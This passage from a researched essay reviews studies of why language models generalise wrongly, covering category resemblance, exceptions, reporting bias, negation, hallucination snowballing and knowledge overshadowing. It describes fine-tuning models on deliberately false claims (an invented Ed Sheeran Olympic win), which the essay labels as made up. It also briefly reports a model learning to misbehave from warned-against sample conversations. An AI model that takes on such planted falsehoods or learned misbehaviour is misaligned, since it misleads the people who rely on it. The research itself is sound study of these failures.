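The test used 2,016 pairs of a category and one of its members, and another 2,016 pairs of a category and a non-member. In half of the non-member pairs, the non-member closely resembled the category. One measure of resemblance came from people's choices of the odd one out among three things. On that measure, a bee is more like a bird (0.92) than a penguin is (0.82). If language models relied only on resemblance, they would be more likely to extend a new property of birds to bees than to penguins.

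Between 79% and 90% of answers agreed with category membership, depending on the model and the measure. On average, the models favoured "yes" even for members that were a poor fit, and only Llama 3 favoured it for close lookalikes from outside the category. The probability of "yes" still rose with resemblance, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.68 on the odd-one-out measure.

The researchers then changed the models' activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes for each token as it processes a prompt. They ran the model on two prompts, say one about birds and orchids and one about birds and robins, then copied part of the activations from the second run into the first and checked whether the answer changed from "no" to "yes". A search procedure learned which part to copy by finding the one that best behaved as if it recorded whether the second thing belongs to the first category. The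 copying worked best at the last token of the second noun, in the middle layers of the network. For the larger Gemma, it produced the predicted answer in 85% of cases on the odd-one-out measure.

If that part of the activations recorded membership alone, the copying should work equally well on pairs where membership and resemblance conflict, such as penguins and bees. But the success rate fell by 17 or 18 points in all four models, to 67% for the larger Gemma. The researchers conclude that membership and resemblance are entangled in the models' representations. The rate fell by only three to five points, however, when they measured resemblance by how words are used in text. The conflicting pairs may also be harder for the models in general, which could explain some of the drop.

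These results suggest that the formula for denials, which gave every member of a category the same category weight, should use a smaller weight for atypical members. A snake is an atypical reptile, so a model that had not learned whether snakes have legs should give "legs" a lower probability than it would for an unfamiliar lizard, and fewer denials should be enough to correct it.

### "All birds can fly"

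In *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization*, Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2024) used real properties, which have known exceptions, unlike invented ones. They tested whether models make the human mistake of accepting "all ducks lay eggs". They used a program to produce exceptions to thousands of generics about animals. An exception to "birds can fly" could be a kind of bird, such as the ostrich, or a circumstance, such as having a broken wing. For 1,000 of the generics, they asked models in separate prompts whether the "all" statement was true and whether the exceptions were true.

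GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rejected the "all" statement and accepted the exceptions for about 71% of the generics. Ignorance of the exceptions could explain the answers for only about 2% of the generics. The published figures imply that for roughly a quarter, the models accepted both the "all" statement and the exceptions. This resembles override, since the models affirmed the general pattern despite recognizing the exceptions when asked about them. But the two questions never appeared together, and people also say "all birds can fly" without meaning to include birds with broken wings.

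In a second test, the researchers put the exception in the same prompt. They asked models for the five best words to put before "birds can fly" and counted how often "all" or "every" was among them. Even a model that listed "most" first and "all" last would count as overgeneralising. Mentioning that penguins cannot fly made GPT-4 less likely to include either word, but made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 more likely to.

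A third test produced the opposite problem. The models were told that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, then asked whether it logically follows that a Yeb has horns. GPT-4 answered "yes" 98.5% of the time and GPT-3.5 88.5%. When the prompt added that some sheep have had their horns removed for safety, GPT-4's rate fell to 72.7% and GPT-3.5's to 11.6%. The logically correct answer was "no" with or without this exception, because the prompt never stated that all sheep have horns. But "yes" was a reasonable guess in both cases, since nothing suggested that the Yeb had lost its horns. Allaway and colleagues suggest that the models may treat the exception as a hint, as people do when someone mentions a fact for no obvious reason.

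In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025) tested 28 models, none newer than 2024, on 20 patterns of default reasoning, which means drawing conclusions that one would withdraw on learning more. In one pattern, it is reasonable to infer from "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird" that Tweety flies, until one learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly. On the less disputed patterns, Claude 3 Opus's answers matched expert judgement 96.5% of the time and GPT-4's 93.5%, while several weaker models did no better than chance. Answers about invented kinds such as "zarpies" closely tracked those about real ones, so the models were responding to the form of the argument and not just to familiar words.

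The good models could therefore apply an exception when the prompt stated it. They were much worse at recognising what follows from a generic such as "birds fly". For the simplest pattern, the 28 models answered "yes" about 80% of the time when asked whether one could reasonably infer the conclusion. They still answered "yes" about 75% of the time when asked whether it followed deductively, which it doesn't. Adding "all" to the premise makes the conclusion follow deductively, but the rate was again about 75%. The models weren't simply answering "yes" to everything, because in 87% of cases they correctly refused to infer that Tweety flies when the prompt said that Tweety doesn't. They seem instead to have treated "birds fly" and "all birds fly" as the same premise.

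Asking the models to reason step by step usually lowered their accuracy. Among models that had scored above 75% without it, the average drop was 11 points. Some of the written reasoning makes the mistake explicitly, citing an exception as proof that the generic is false. The result may not hold for models trained specifically to reason in steps, such as OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken list among the models still to be tested.

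### Facts slipped into BERT's training

A model that can pass a property from birds to robins in a prompt may still not do so while it is learning. Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested this on BERT. They trained the smaller version from scratch on Wikipedia and a collection of books, for a million steps, and saved a copy every 50,000 steps. Into each copy's next batch of training text they inserted 20 statements such as "birds can fly". They let the model update its parameters once and measured how much more probable the implied fact had become:

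change = log *p*(fact | parameters after the update) − log *p*(fact | parameters before it)

For comparison, they measured the same change for a false counterpart, such as "robins can swim". If BERT were learning to draw the inference, the true statement should gain more than the false one, and the difference should grow during training.

Porada and colleagues tested whether BERT infers facts about animals from related facts during training, and found no clear evidence that it does. Late in training, updating BERT on the statement that birds can fly raised the probability of "robins can fly" no more than that of "robins can swim". Updating it on the statement that robins are birds raised the probability of the false statement more than the true one. The false statements had started out less probable and so had more room to rise, but the researchers still found no clear difference when they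 compared rankings instead. Over the million training steps, BERT came to favour the true statements about robins. The researchers conclude that it learned them from words that occur together in the text, not by reasoning from other facts.

This finding counts against one explanation of the snake error, in which a model learns that animals have legs and that snakes are animals, then infers that snakes have legs. The toy corpus didn't rely on that inference, because it never states that animals in general have legs. But the finding is also hard to reconcile with an explanation based on similarity. "Birds" and "robins" occur in similar sentences, so learning that birds can fly should have made the model favour flying over swimming for robins at least slightly.

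The amount of training may explain the conflict with the daxing robin result. Porada and colleagues updated their model only once, while Misra and colleagues first trained theirs to judge whether statements were true, then taught it the new property until it had fully learned it. Similar preparation made a large difference in Porada's own experiment, where the same BERT got 89% of such questions right after extra training on examples of the inference. A single update also can't reproduce ordinary training, in which a model sees a common property like having legs many thousands of times.

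It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models. This version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, and GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many. GPT-4's near-perfect score on the Yeb question doesn't resolve this, because both premises were in the prompt. A direct test would add facts to a large model's training data and check what else the model learned from them, which is expensive but now feasible.

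### Exceptions that few people write about

None of these experiments tests real exceptions that text seldom mentions, which is where the pattern-completion account makes its clearest prediction. Two papers from 2026 come close. *LECAT* (2026) studies how a model's training data affects its memory for categories and its generalisations from them, and cites flightless penguins as the kind of exception that people learn easily. But penguins are a poor test of gap-filling, because so many texts say that they can't fly. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) tests whether a model will extend a property to "my bear" after reading that all bears, some bears or just "bears" have it. The properties are invented to keep the model's existing knowledge from affecting the answer, so there are no real exceptions to get wrong.

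A direct test on little-known exceptions, such as legless lizards, is hard to find, though it would not be difficult to run. An experimenter could pair each legless species with a legged lizard that people write about equally rarely, and ask a model about both in several wordings. If the model answered that both have legs, its error would likely come from the category default that lizards have legs. If it answered correctly about both, it had probably learned the facts. If it answered that neither has legs, it might be copying from snakes, or treating any question about an obscure reptile as a trick question.

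The test would need carefully chosen animal names, because some names give away the answer. "Legless lizard" contains it, and "slow worm", the common name of a European species, suggests it. That species' scientific name, *Anguis fragilis*, is also a hint, because *anguis* is Latin for snake.

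## Facts that text leaves unsaid, and what models learn from denials

The gap-filling version of the account assumes that a model's training text lacks the fact it needs. The toy corpus was built that way, but real text is more likely to omit the rule than the exception. Hardly anyone writes that dogs have legs, because every reader knows it, but plenty of people write that snakes have none. This raises the questions of how a model learns the pattern and how often the exception is missing from its training text.

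### What people don't bother to write

Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often people write about something and how often it is the case. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it with a program that extracts general claims from books, news, blogs and Wikipedia. The program found almost a million instances of the claim that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 of the claim that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appears 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million. The same text describes people as late fifteen times as often as it describes them as on time.

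A program that takes such frequencies at face value will draw false conclusions. Cyc, a long-running project to give computers common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its knowledge base included only famous people from that period.

Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers in a conversation should give listeners as much information as they need and no more. People therefore mention that a man has one leg, but not that he has two. This suggests that writers will also mention when an animal has no legs. However, people also leave out unusual facts they consider trivial, and few readers care about a skink's missing front legs.

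Ordinary facts get into text indirectly. Somebody who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" suggests that trees usually have some. Likewise, "snakes have no legs" suggests that similar animals do. A model could therefore learn what is typical of a category from text that never states it, and a denial about one animal could even strengthen the default for the others.

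Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested how well models make up for what people omit. They used US statistics to estimate how often people do various things in a lifetime, then compared those rates with the probabilities that BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 assigned to the verbs. The models were more accurate than raw word counts for blinking and eating, but less accurate for breathing and thinking. On a standard measure of distance between distributions, where zero is a perfect match, the word counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. The models exaggerated rare events even more than the text does, and BERT's most probable verb after "The person is" was "killed".

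Shwartz and Choi also hid the colour words in Wikipedia sentences and had BERT and RoBERTa guess them. The models were right about half the time. Shwartz and Choi think the models generalised too far, confusing colours because colour words occur in similar contexts. If so, the models were misled by a similarity between the possible answers, whereas in the snake example the similarity is between the animals. The text was also a poor guide to the usual colours of things. In the Wikipedia sentences, the colour that most often came before "banana" was green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that models' colour judgements matched this kind of biased text more closely than they matched human perception, and that the models did worst on objects with a single usual colour.

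### Learning from silence

The main objection to the premise is that a learner could infer that snakes have no legs without ever reading it. Text about snakes often contains words like "slither" and "coil", and seldom "paw" or "walk". If snakes had legs, some of that text would mention them, so a good learner could treat the absence as evidence.

A rough calculation shows when this works. Let *p* be the category rate, as before, and let *r* be the share of sentences about a legged animal that mention its legs, its feet or its walking. Suppose that a model has read *m* sentences about a new animal, that none of them mentions any of these things, and that sentences about legless animals never do. Then

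odds of legs = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*)ᵐ

If *p* is 0.9 and *r* is 0.02, the probability of legs is still 0.88 after ten sentences, but it falls to 0.54 after 100 and to 0.02 after 300. People have written far more than 300 sentences about snakes, so silence alone would be enough to make legs improbable. For a caecilian that appears in a few dozen sentences, silence would barely change the estimate. Text about obscure species also tends to cover where they live and who first described them, which makes *r* smaller. If *r* is 0.005, the probability takes about 440 sentences to fall to one half, compared with about 110 when *r* is 0.02.

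So the objection holds for snakes and other subjects that people discuss at length, but not for rare subjects, which is where the pattern-completion account predicts errors.

Because of reporting bias, silence can also be evidence for the default. Gordon and Van Durme describe earlier work on this. A writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen seldom adds that the person was born in Canada, but is likely to mention it if the person was born in Egypt. A reader who knows this habit can assume a Canadian birthplace when none is given, and could likewise assume that an animal has legs when the text doesn't say they are missing. Text about a little-known caecilian may not say whether it has legs, and the right conclusion then depends on how reliably people mention legs when they are present and when they are absent.

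Some systems deliberately treat a missing fact as evidence that it is false. Arnaout and Razniewski (2023), in *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?*, compared several ways of producing denials that are true and worth stating. "Penguins can't fly" qualifies, while "penguins can't run for presidency" is true but pointless. One method uses a database to find the entities most similar to a subject, looks for a property listed for them but not for the subject, and infers that the subject lacks it. For example, the database lists the Nobel Prize in Physics for Max Planck and Albert Einstein but not for Stephen Hawking, so the method infers that Hawking never won it. The snake error also starts from similar cases, but it concludes that the subject shares their property.

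The method depends on how complete the database is. An expert judged 86% of the method's top five denials correct for named subjects such as Tom Cruise, but only 64% for everyday concepts such as jogging. The May 2023 version of ChatGPT, given three examples to follow, scored 74% and 58%. People paid to write such statements scored 69% in both categories, partly because many of their sentences contained a negative word but had a positive meaning, such as "Lebanon isn't devoid of historical sites".

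Whether language models learn from omissions in this way is less clear. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) proves that they could in principle. The proof assumes that all text comes from speakers who never say anything redundant. After "I have two cats", such a speaker would not add "I have a cat". A perfect model of their text would give the second sentence a very low probability after the first, and one could use such probabilities to work out which sentences follow from which.

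Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2. For two sentences *x* and *y* they computed

*E* = log *p*(*x*, *y*) − log *p*(*x*, end) − log *p*(*y*, *y*) + log *p*(*y*, end)

where "end" means that the text stops there. In theory, a score near zero means that *y* follows from *x*, and a higher score means that it doesn't. On most of the tests the score did separate the two cases better than chance, but in the wrong direction. Sentences that followed from the previous one tended to be more probable than others.

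The reason seems to be that people repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something. Merrill and colleagues found that at least one sentence in a thousand followed logically from the five before it, whereas speakers who avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence perhaps once in 100,000. So models pick up indirect patterns in what people say and leave out, and better models do this more accurately. But people's real habits of omission are messier than Grice's principle suggests. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a model infers that an animal lacks something because text about the animal never mentions it.

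### "Birds cannot fly"

Text also contains some outright denials, but not many. Nora Kassner, who studies how models handle negation, told Quanta Magazine that people don't list the days on which they were not born, because stating their date of birth rules out every other date (*Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't*, 2023).

The shortage is worst in picture captions. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, estimate that 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, use negation to describe the picture. People don't normally caption a photograph of a dog and a cat "there are no parrots". Models trained only on LAION were given four captions that each said what an object was not, and they chose the correct one 12 or 13% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They had in effect ignored the word "not" and chosen captions that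 named something in the picture. Training larger models on more captions hardly helped. The best model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored 64.7%. The shortage is easy to fix by changing the instructions for writing captions. When the researchers told people to mention what was absent, 52 of 100 captions did so, compared with 2 under ordinary instructions.

Negation is far more common in ordinary text, appearing in 23 to 30% of sentences according to a count cited in *Say What You Mean!* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023). But no amount of text could include a denial of every falsehood, because there are too many.

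Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether denials changed models' answers. They added words like "not" to thousands of fill-in-the-blank questions and compared the results. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated version. It also answered "Plato" both when asked what Platonism is named after and when asked what it is not named after. Adding a single unrelated word could also change the answer. BERT completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk".

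In this case BERT seems to have filled the blank with the word that usually accompanies "birds", with little influence from the rest of the sentence. It wasn't missing the fact that birds fly. The test was also a little unfair, since BERT could not leave the blank empty.

To test whether the rarity of denials was the cause, Kassner and Schütze trained a new copy of BERT from scratch on artificial text with as many denials as affirmations. The text described 200 invented subjects using ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad". For 70% of the subjects, it included both forms of each fact, such as "*x* is good" and "*x* is not bad". For the others, it included only one form, and the test asked for the other. BERT reproduced both affirmative and negative statements it had read with an accuracy of 0.9. Its accuracy was 0.2 on the statements it had to infer, so balancing the text had not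 taught it to infer denials it hadn't read. When the researchers then trained BERT to label sentences true or false, it labeled all the unseen ones correctly.

Newer models handle "not" better. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B build an internal representation of the whole negative phrase, so that "not gas" makes "liquid" and "solid" more probable. It also reports a weaker mechanism that suppresses words related to the thing denied. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* reports that larger models may handle negation better, although *This is not a Disimprovement* (Barreto and Jana) still describes it as a challenge.

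### Lions in the ocean

If a model makes an error because it lacks the fact, it should do badly however the question is asked. Chen and colleagues tested this with 4,000 combinations of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "lion, located at, ocean", half of them true and half false. In one task, models answered yes-or-no questions, such as "do lions live in the ocean?" In the other, they had to write a short factual sentence from the three keywords. For a false combination, the sentence had to be a denial, such as "lions don't live in the ocean".

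With two worked examples in the prompt, one true and one false, Google's Flan-T5 11B correctly answered 81.0% of the questions about false combinations, but 15.9% of the sentences it wrote about the same combinations were correct. The scores were 81.7% and 38.0% for OpenAI's Codex, and 82.0% and 69.8% for ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues call this gap between answering and writing a belief conflict.

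These results are evidence against the idea that the model simply lacks the relevant information. Flan-T5 could not have answered four fifths of the questions correctly without some of it, and it wasn't just answering "no" to everything, because it also got 84.1% of the true combinations right. It may have answered "no" only because "lion" and "ocean" seldom appear together, without ever learning where lions live. Even so, it had learned from what text leaves unsaid that lions don't live in the ocean, and it still failed to use that fact when writing.

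The keywords don't seem to explain most of the gap between the two tasks, though three words in a row might encourage a model to combine them. When the researchers used keywords for the yes-or-no task, accuracy dropped by only four points in the model they tested, a version of InstructGPT. When they used questions for the writing task, its scores rose nearly to the level of the yes-or-no task, seemingly because the model treated the task as answering the question. Without examples, it began about 85% of its sentences with "yes" or "no". The data also contained some mistakes, including a combination that made horses a kind of bird, but too few to explain a gap of 65 points.

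The writing errors came partly from words that often appear together. Codex and two versions of InstructGPT did worst on the false combinations whose words most often shared a sentence. For example, worms and birds are often mentioned together, and one model wrote "Worms can eat birds." This error fits override, but it is hard to call an analogy, since the things most similar to worms don't eat birds either. Putting more examples of denials in the prompt reduced the errors, as did having the model write out a deduction first. Writing out a deduction raised Codex's score on false combinations from 38.0% to 56.6% but lowered its score on true ones from 96.6% to 86.9%.

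These models are all obsolete, and ChatGPT's gap was already much smaller than Flan-T5's. Researchers have found other cases in which a model had learned a fact but didn't use it, some in much newer models.

### Warnings that a claim is false

Chen's experiment tested models that had finished training. In May 2026, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues published *Negation Neglect*, which examines what models learn from denials in their training text.

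Researchers made up six false claims, including that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics and that Queen Elizabeth II wrote a graduate-level programming textbook. For each claim, they generated varied documents that presented it as true, then added several sentences before and after each document warning that the story was false and that nobody should believe it. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large Chinese model, on the documents for each claim. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a relatively small amount of new text. They then asked each copy 50 questions in four formats and counted how often its answers treated the claim as true.

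| Documents used for fine-tuning | Answers that treated the claim as true |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Claim presented as true, no warnings | 92.4% |
| The same, with warnings before and after | 88.6% |
| The same, with warnings and the correct facts | 39.9% |
| Denial inside the sentence | 0% and 7% (two claims tested) |

The warnings made almost no difference, and repeating them before and after every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help much either. When the researchers labelled the claims as fiction or gave them a 3% chance of being true, over 97% of a smaller Qwen model's answers still treated them as true. GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 showed the same effect. One model also learned to misbehave from sample conversations that carried warnings against the misbehaviour, though other models did not.

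The models could interpret the warnings correctly. When given the same documents in the prompt, without fine-tuning, they treated the claims as true in only 15.3% of answers. Including correct information in the training documents, such as the name of the real winner, Noah Lyles, helped more than warnings did, though it helped least with the more plausible claims. Writing the denial into the sentence itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win the 100m gold", did work.

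This may happen because a model is trained to predict every token of a document. It can learn to predict the warning as a separate piece of text, but to predict the rest of the document, it still has to make "gold" more probable after "Sheeran". When the sentence itself is a denial, the model also has to predict the word "not".

Mayne and colleagues tested part of this explanation. They fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on documents with warnings, along with 150 questions whose answers didn't endorse the claim. The model learned to reject the claim and still predicted the documents just as well as a model trained without those answers. But when they removed the answers and continued training on the documents, the model soon went back to treating the claim as true. They don't know why training leads the model to accept the claim rather than reject it.

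Even the successful kind of denial had a side effect. The 7% in the table comes from the claim that an invented man, Brennan Holloway, works as a dentist. After training on documents that said he was not a dentist, the model denied the claim in open-ended answers but sometimes wrote "dentist" when filling in a blank. Excluding words about dentistry from the loss lowered the figure to 1.6%. Denials that snakes have legs may similarly make a model more likely to write "legs" when filling in a blank about snakes.

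So "snakes do not have legs" should teach a model the fact, while a passage about snakes' legs with a separate warning that it is false may teach the opposite. In the earlier estimate for *n* denials, such a passage might have to count as evidence for legs. Most real denials about snakes are of the first kind. "Legless" and "limbless" probably work too, because the denial is part of the word, but the experiment didn't test them.

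Retracted scientific papers are a more worrying case, because the retraction notice is usually separate from the findings. In the researchers' rough early tests, some models repeated a retracted paper's findings, yet correctly identified the paper as retracted when asked about it. But those models might also have been trained on copies from before the retraction.

All of these results come from fine-tuning on many documents about one claim. A model trained from scratch reads such documents mixed in with everything else, including other accounts of the same race, and has to predict those too. Ordinary training must deal with falsehoods better than this experiment suggests, since models have read a lot about Harry Potter and don't present Hogwarts as a real school.

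## Falsehoods stated although the truth was learned, since 2021

A model learns that Hogwarts is fictional because people write about it as fiction, but people who repeat common misconceptions usually believe them and state them as fact. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat misconceptions and conspiracy theories. One question asks who really caused 9/11. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. A larger model reproduces its training text more accurately, including its mistakes.

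TruthfulQA is now a poor guide to the truthfulness of new models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) reports evidence of contamination, meaning that test questions have leaked into training text, and *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) flags Gemma 7B in particular. The wording of the answers can also give away which one is true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) audits the test for such cues and offers a cleaned subset of the original items. A high score could now mean that a model is truthful, has seen the questions, or has learned how true answers tend to sound.

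The snake example doesn't explain why models repeat misconceptions. A model that repeats a myth completes a sentence about one thing from other sentences about the same thing, so similar things hardly matter. The earlier formula for denials makes this clear if we add *m*, the number of sentences that assert the falsehood:

estimated probability of the falsehood = (*a* × *p* + *m*) / (*a* + *m* + *n*)

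With a category weight of 4, a category rate of 0.9, 60 assertions and 40 denials, the estimate is 63.6/104, or 0.61, compared with 0.60 without the category. A model that learned only the myth was not filling a gap or overriding a known fact. If it had also learned the correction, the myth outweighed a known fact through repetition rather than analogy.

### Defending a wrong answer

A model can also state a falsehood because it fits something the model has just written. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 said no and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. But 13 × 745 is 9685, and 9677 is prime. When the researchers asked in a separate session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

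"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" (2023) tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on 1,500 yes-or-no questions, 500 of each of three types. The first type asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime, and the answer was always yes. The second asked whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the third asked whether a list of twelve flights contained a route between two cities. The answer to both of these types was always no. To justify a wrong answer, a model would therefore have to give something checkable, such as a factor, a senator's name or a flight.

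GPT-4 was wrong 83.4% of the time and ChatGPT 60.1%. When the models were asked separately about their own false claims, GPT-4 rejected 87.0% of its claims and ChatGPT 67.4%. GPT-4 made 374 mistakes on the prime numbers, and in 346 of those cases it rejected the factors it had given.

The errors seem to start with the first word. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, and a model has to compute that token in a single pass through the network. Theoretical results suggest that one pass is not enough for large problems of this kind. The rest of the response then has to fit the answer already given. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, the error rate fell to 3.9% for GPT-4 and 9.4% for ChatGPT. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes, and in 55 of them it used a claim that it rejected when asked separately. Many newer models reason before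 they answer, which should make such errors rarer.

Neither version of the pattern-completion account explains the false factor. GPT-4 apparently knew the fact about 13, and no fact about similar numbers outweighed it. The account could explain the opening "no", since only about one number in nine between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and a model that can't do the calculation in time may fall back on the more common answer, "not prime". But that doesn't explain the senator answers, because GPT-4 said "yes" to 87% of the questions even though most combinations of state and college had no such senator.

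The same default also casts some doubt on the separate checks. Few numbers are divisible by 13, so a model might answer "no" by default, and one that always did so would appear to recognise every false factor. ChatGPT didn't always answer "no", since it rejected its own factors in only 37% of cases. The researchers don't report how often GPT-4 accepted true factors, which is needed to rule this out for GPT-4.

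### Knowledge overshadowing

To demonstrate override, an experimenter needs to know what was in a model's training text and how often it appeared. The group that has done the most work on this, led by a different Zhang, published *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where one part of a question outweighs another, so that the answer fits only the dominant part. The researchers asked OLMo, whose training text is public, for outstanding female AI scientists, and its list included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

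In that example, OLMo may have had little to override, because the researchers counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the training text and none of female ones. A better example is OLMo's reply of "You are referring to Albert Einstein" when asked who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity. The training text contained plenty of both the affirmative and the negative, with counts of 11,365 and 7,265.

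*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which models were trained from scratch on sentences of random tokens. Each sentence had a part it shared with others, a part that distinguished it, and an ending. The researchers illustrate the design with "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". If many sentences share one ending and a few have another, a model may give the common ending to a rare beginning and produce "Happy Groundhog Year". The toy corpus would present a very similar case if it also contained "Snakes have scales" and the model still wrote "Snakes have legs" because nine other animals do.

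The researchers measured the error rate relative to how well the model had learned the common sentences:

*R* = *p*(common ending | rare beginning) / *p*(common ending | common beginning)

They then varied one factor at a time and found that *R* rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each:

*R* = α log(*P* / *P*₀)

*R* = β log(*L* / *L*₀)

*R* = γ log(*S* / *S*₀)

*P* is the number of common sentences for each rare one. *L* is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it, *S* is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants. Under this law, raising *P* from 10 to 20 adds as much error as raising it from 50 to 100. This growth can't continue forever, because *R* has a ceiling at around 1. In the 2024 experiments with random tokens, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B had reached 100% at a ratio of 100 to 1.

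The law is a reasonable approximation below that ceiling. In 2024 the group fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on invented events and their dates, and the model's error rate was 45.7% at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 70.5% at 100 to 1. A logarithmic curve through those two points gives 56% at 25 to 1 and 63% at 50 to 1, while the measured rates were 50.4% and 58.8%. The researchers also used the law from the random-token experiments to predict errors in models fine-tuned on ordinary language, and the predictions were off by an average of 8% of the true rate.

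Prompt length is the least obvious of the three factors. GPT-4o was asked how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box is to be alive when the box is opened. It answered 0% to a short version of the question, but 50% to a longer version that listed the other contents of the famous thought experiment. The longer version still included the word "dead", but the word made up a smaller part of the prompt.

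The claim that larger models override more rare facts is harder to accept, because larger models also seem to learn more of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Kandpal and colleagues in which accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size.

The result may depend on how far training has progressed. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, trained four models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random sentences and tested them after every pass through the data. The relative error rate climbed to nearly 100%, stayed there for a while, then fell as the models learned the rare sentences. Larger models began making the error sooner but also recovered sooner. Early in training, the rare sentences account for only a small part of the loss, so the common ones cause most of the changes to the parameters.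 Once the model has learned the common sentences, most of the remaining loss comes from the rare ones, and the model starts to learn them.

This is the same kind of error as the pine tree's leaves in Rumelhart's network of living things, and it is closer to gap-filling than to override for the same reason. Zhang's group trained its models until they converged, so unfinished training may not explain its results. But we can't tell from a high error rate alone whether a model has learned a fact and failed to use it.

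The group's proposed remedy is better evidence of override. It runs the model twice, once on the full prompt and once with the overshadowed word hidden, and scores each candidate answer *y* by

score = log *p*(*y* | full prompt) − log *p*(*y* | prompt without the word)

Subtraction removes the advantage of answers that are probable with or without the hidden word and favors those that depend on it. Without further training, this raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0% on questions about the dates of events, and from 20.8% to 46.8% on the random sentences. Subtraction could hardly have produced the right answers unless the model had learned something that linked them to the rare word. For roughly a quarter of the questions, a common pattern therefore seems to have kept the model from using something it had learned. The model may or may not have learned the facts behind the questions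 it still got wrong.

### Words that set off an error

Experiments with random tokens specify the competing pattern in advance. With an ordinary error, somebody has to find it. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, look for the words in a prompt that bring about a particular false answer, even if those words aren't next to each other. They measure the association between words *s* in the prompt and words *o* in the output as

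Ψ(*o*, *s*) = log [ *p*(*o* | *s*) / *p*(*o*) ]

If a name appears in 1% of all answers but in 5% of answers to prompts that contain a certain phrase, then Ψ is the natural log of 5, or about 1.6. On this view, a model gives a false answer when the prompt's associations with that answer outweigh its associations with the true one.

One of their prompts describes a successful singer, born in New York, whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would be correct, but OLMo favoured singers born elsewhere, such as Elton John. Adding the sentence "He never watched the Lion King" made Elton John even more likely, presumably because John wrote songs for the film. Analogy could not explain this, because the film and the singer are not similar and only appear in the same texts. Other researchers have studied the effect of such irrelevant context in more detail.

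To find the words responsible, Sun and colleagues replaced random parts of a prompt to produce 512 variants and searched for the combination of words that best predicted the error. They then put only those words into new prompts, surrounded by other text. When they kept half of the original tokens, Llama 70B repeated the false answer 46.5% of the time on average, compared with 19.8% when the words were chosen by the best standard method for finding influential words. The test included questions about primes and senators, so even errors on these questions depend partly on particular words.

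A result with GPT-4o looks much more like the snake example. The researchers gave it the web address of a 2014 preprint and asked for a summary. GPT-4o instead described the famous paper that introduced Adam, a method for training neural networks. It did so again when they surrounded parts of the address with gibberish or with a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon. The address reveals little beyond the date, so GPT-4o apparently chose one of the best-known papers from around that time. This is a category default, and GPT-4o most likely hadn't learned which paper the address belongs to, because few people write out a preprint's address next to its title.

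The framework covers nearly every kind of error, including snowballing and overshadowing, so it is open to the earlier complaint that an account which fits everything predicts nothing. However, it does make one testable prediction. If these associations come from training, the words that trigger an error should often appear in the same documents as the false answer. In OLMo's training text they did, and the correlation between how often they appeared together and how reliably the words reproduced the error was 0.72.

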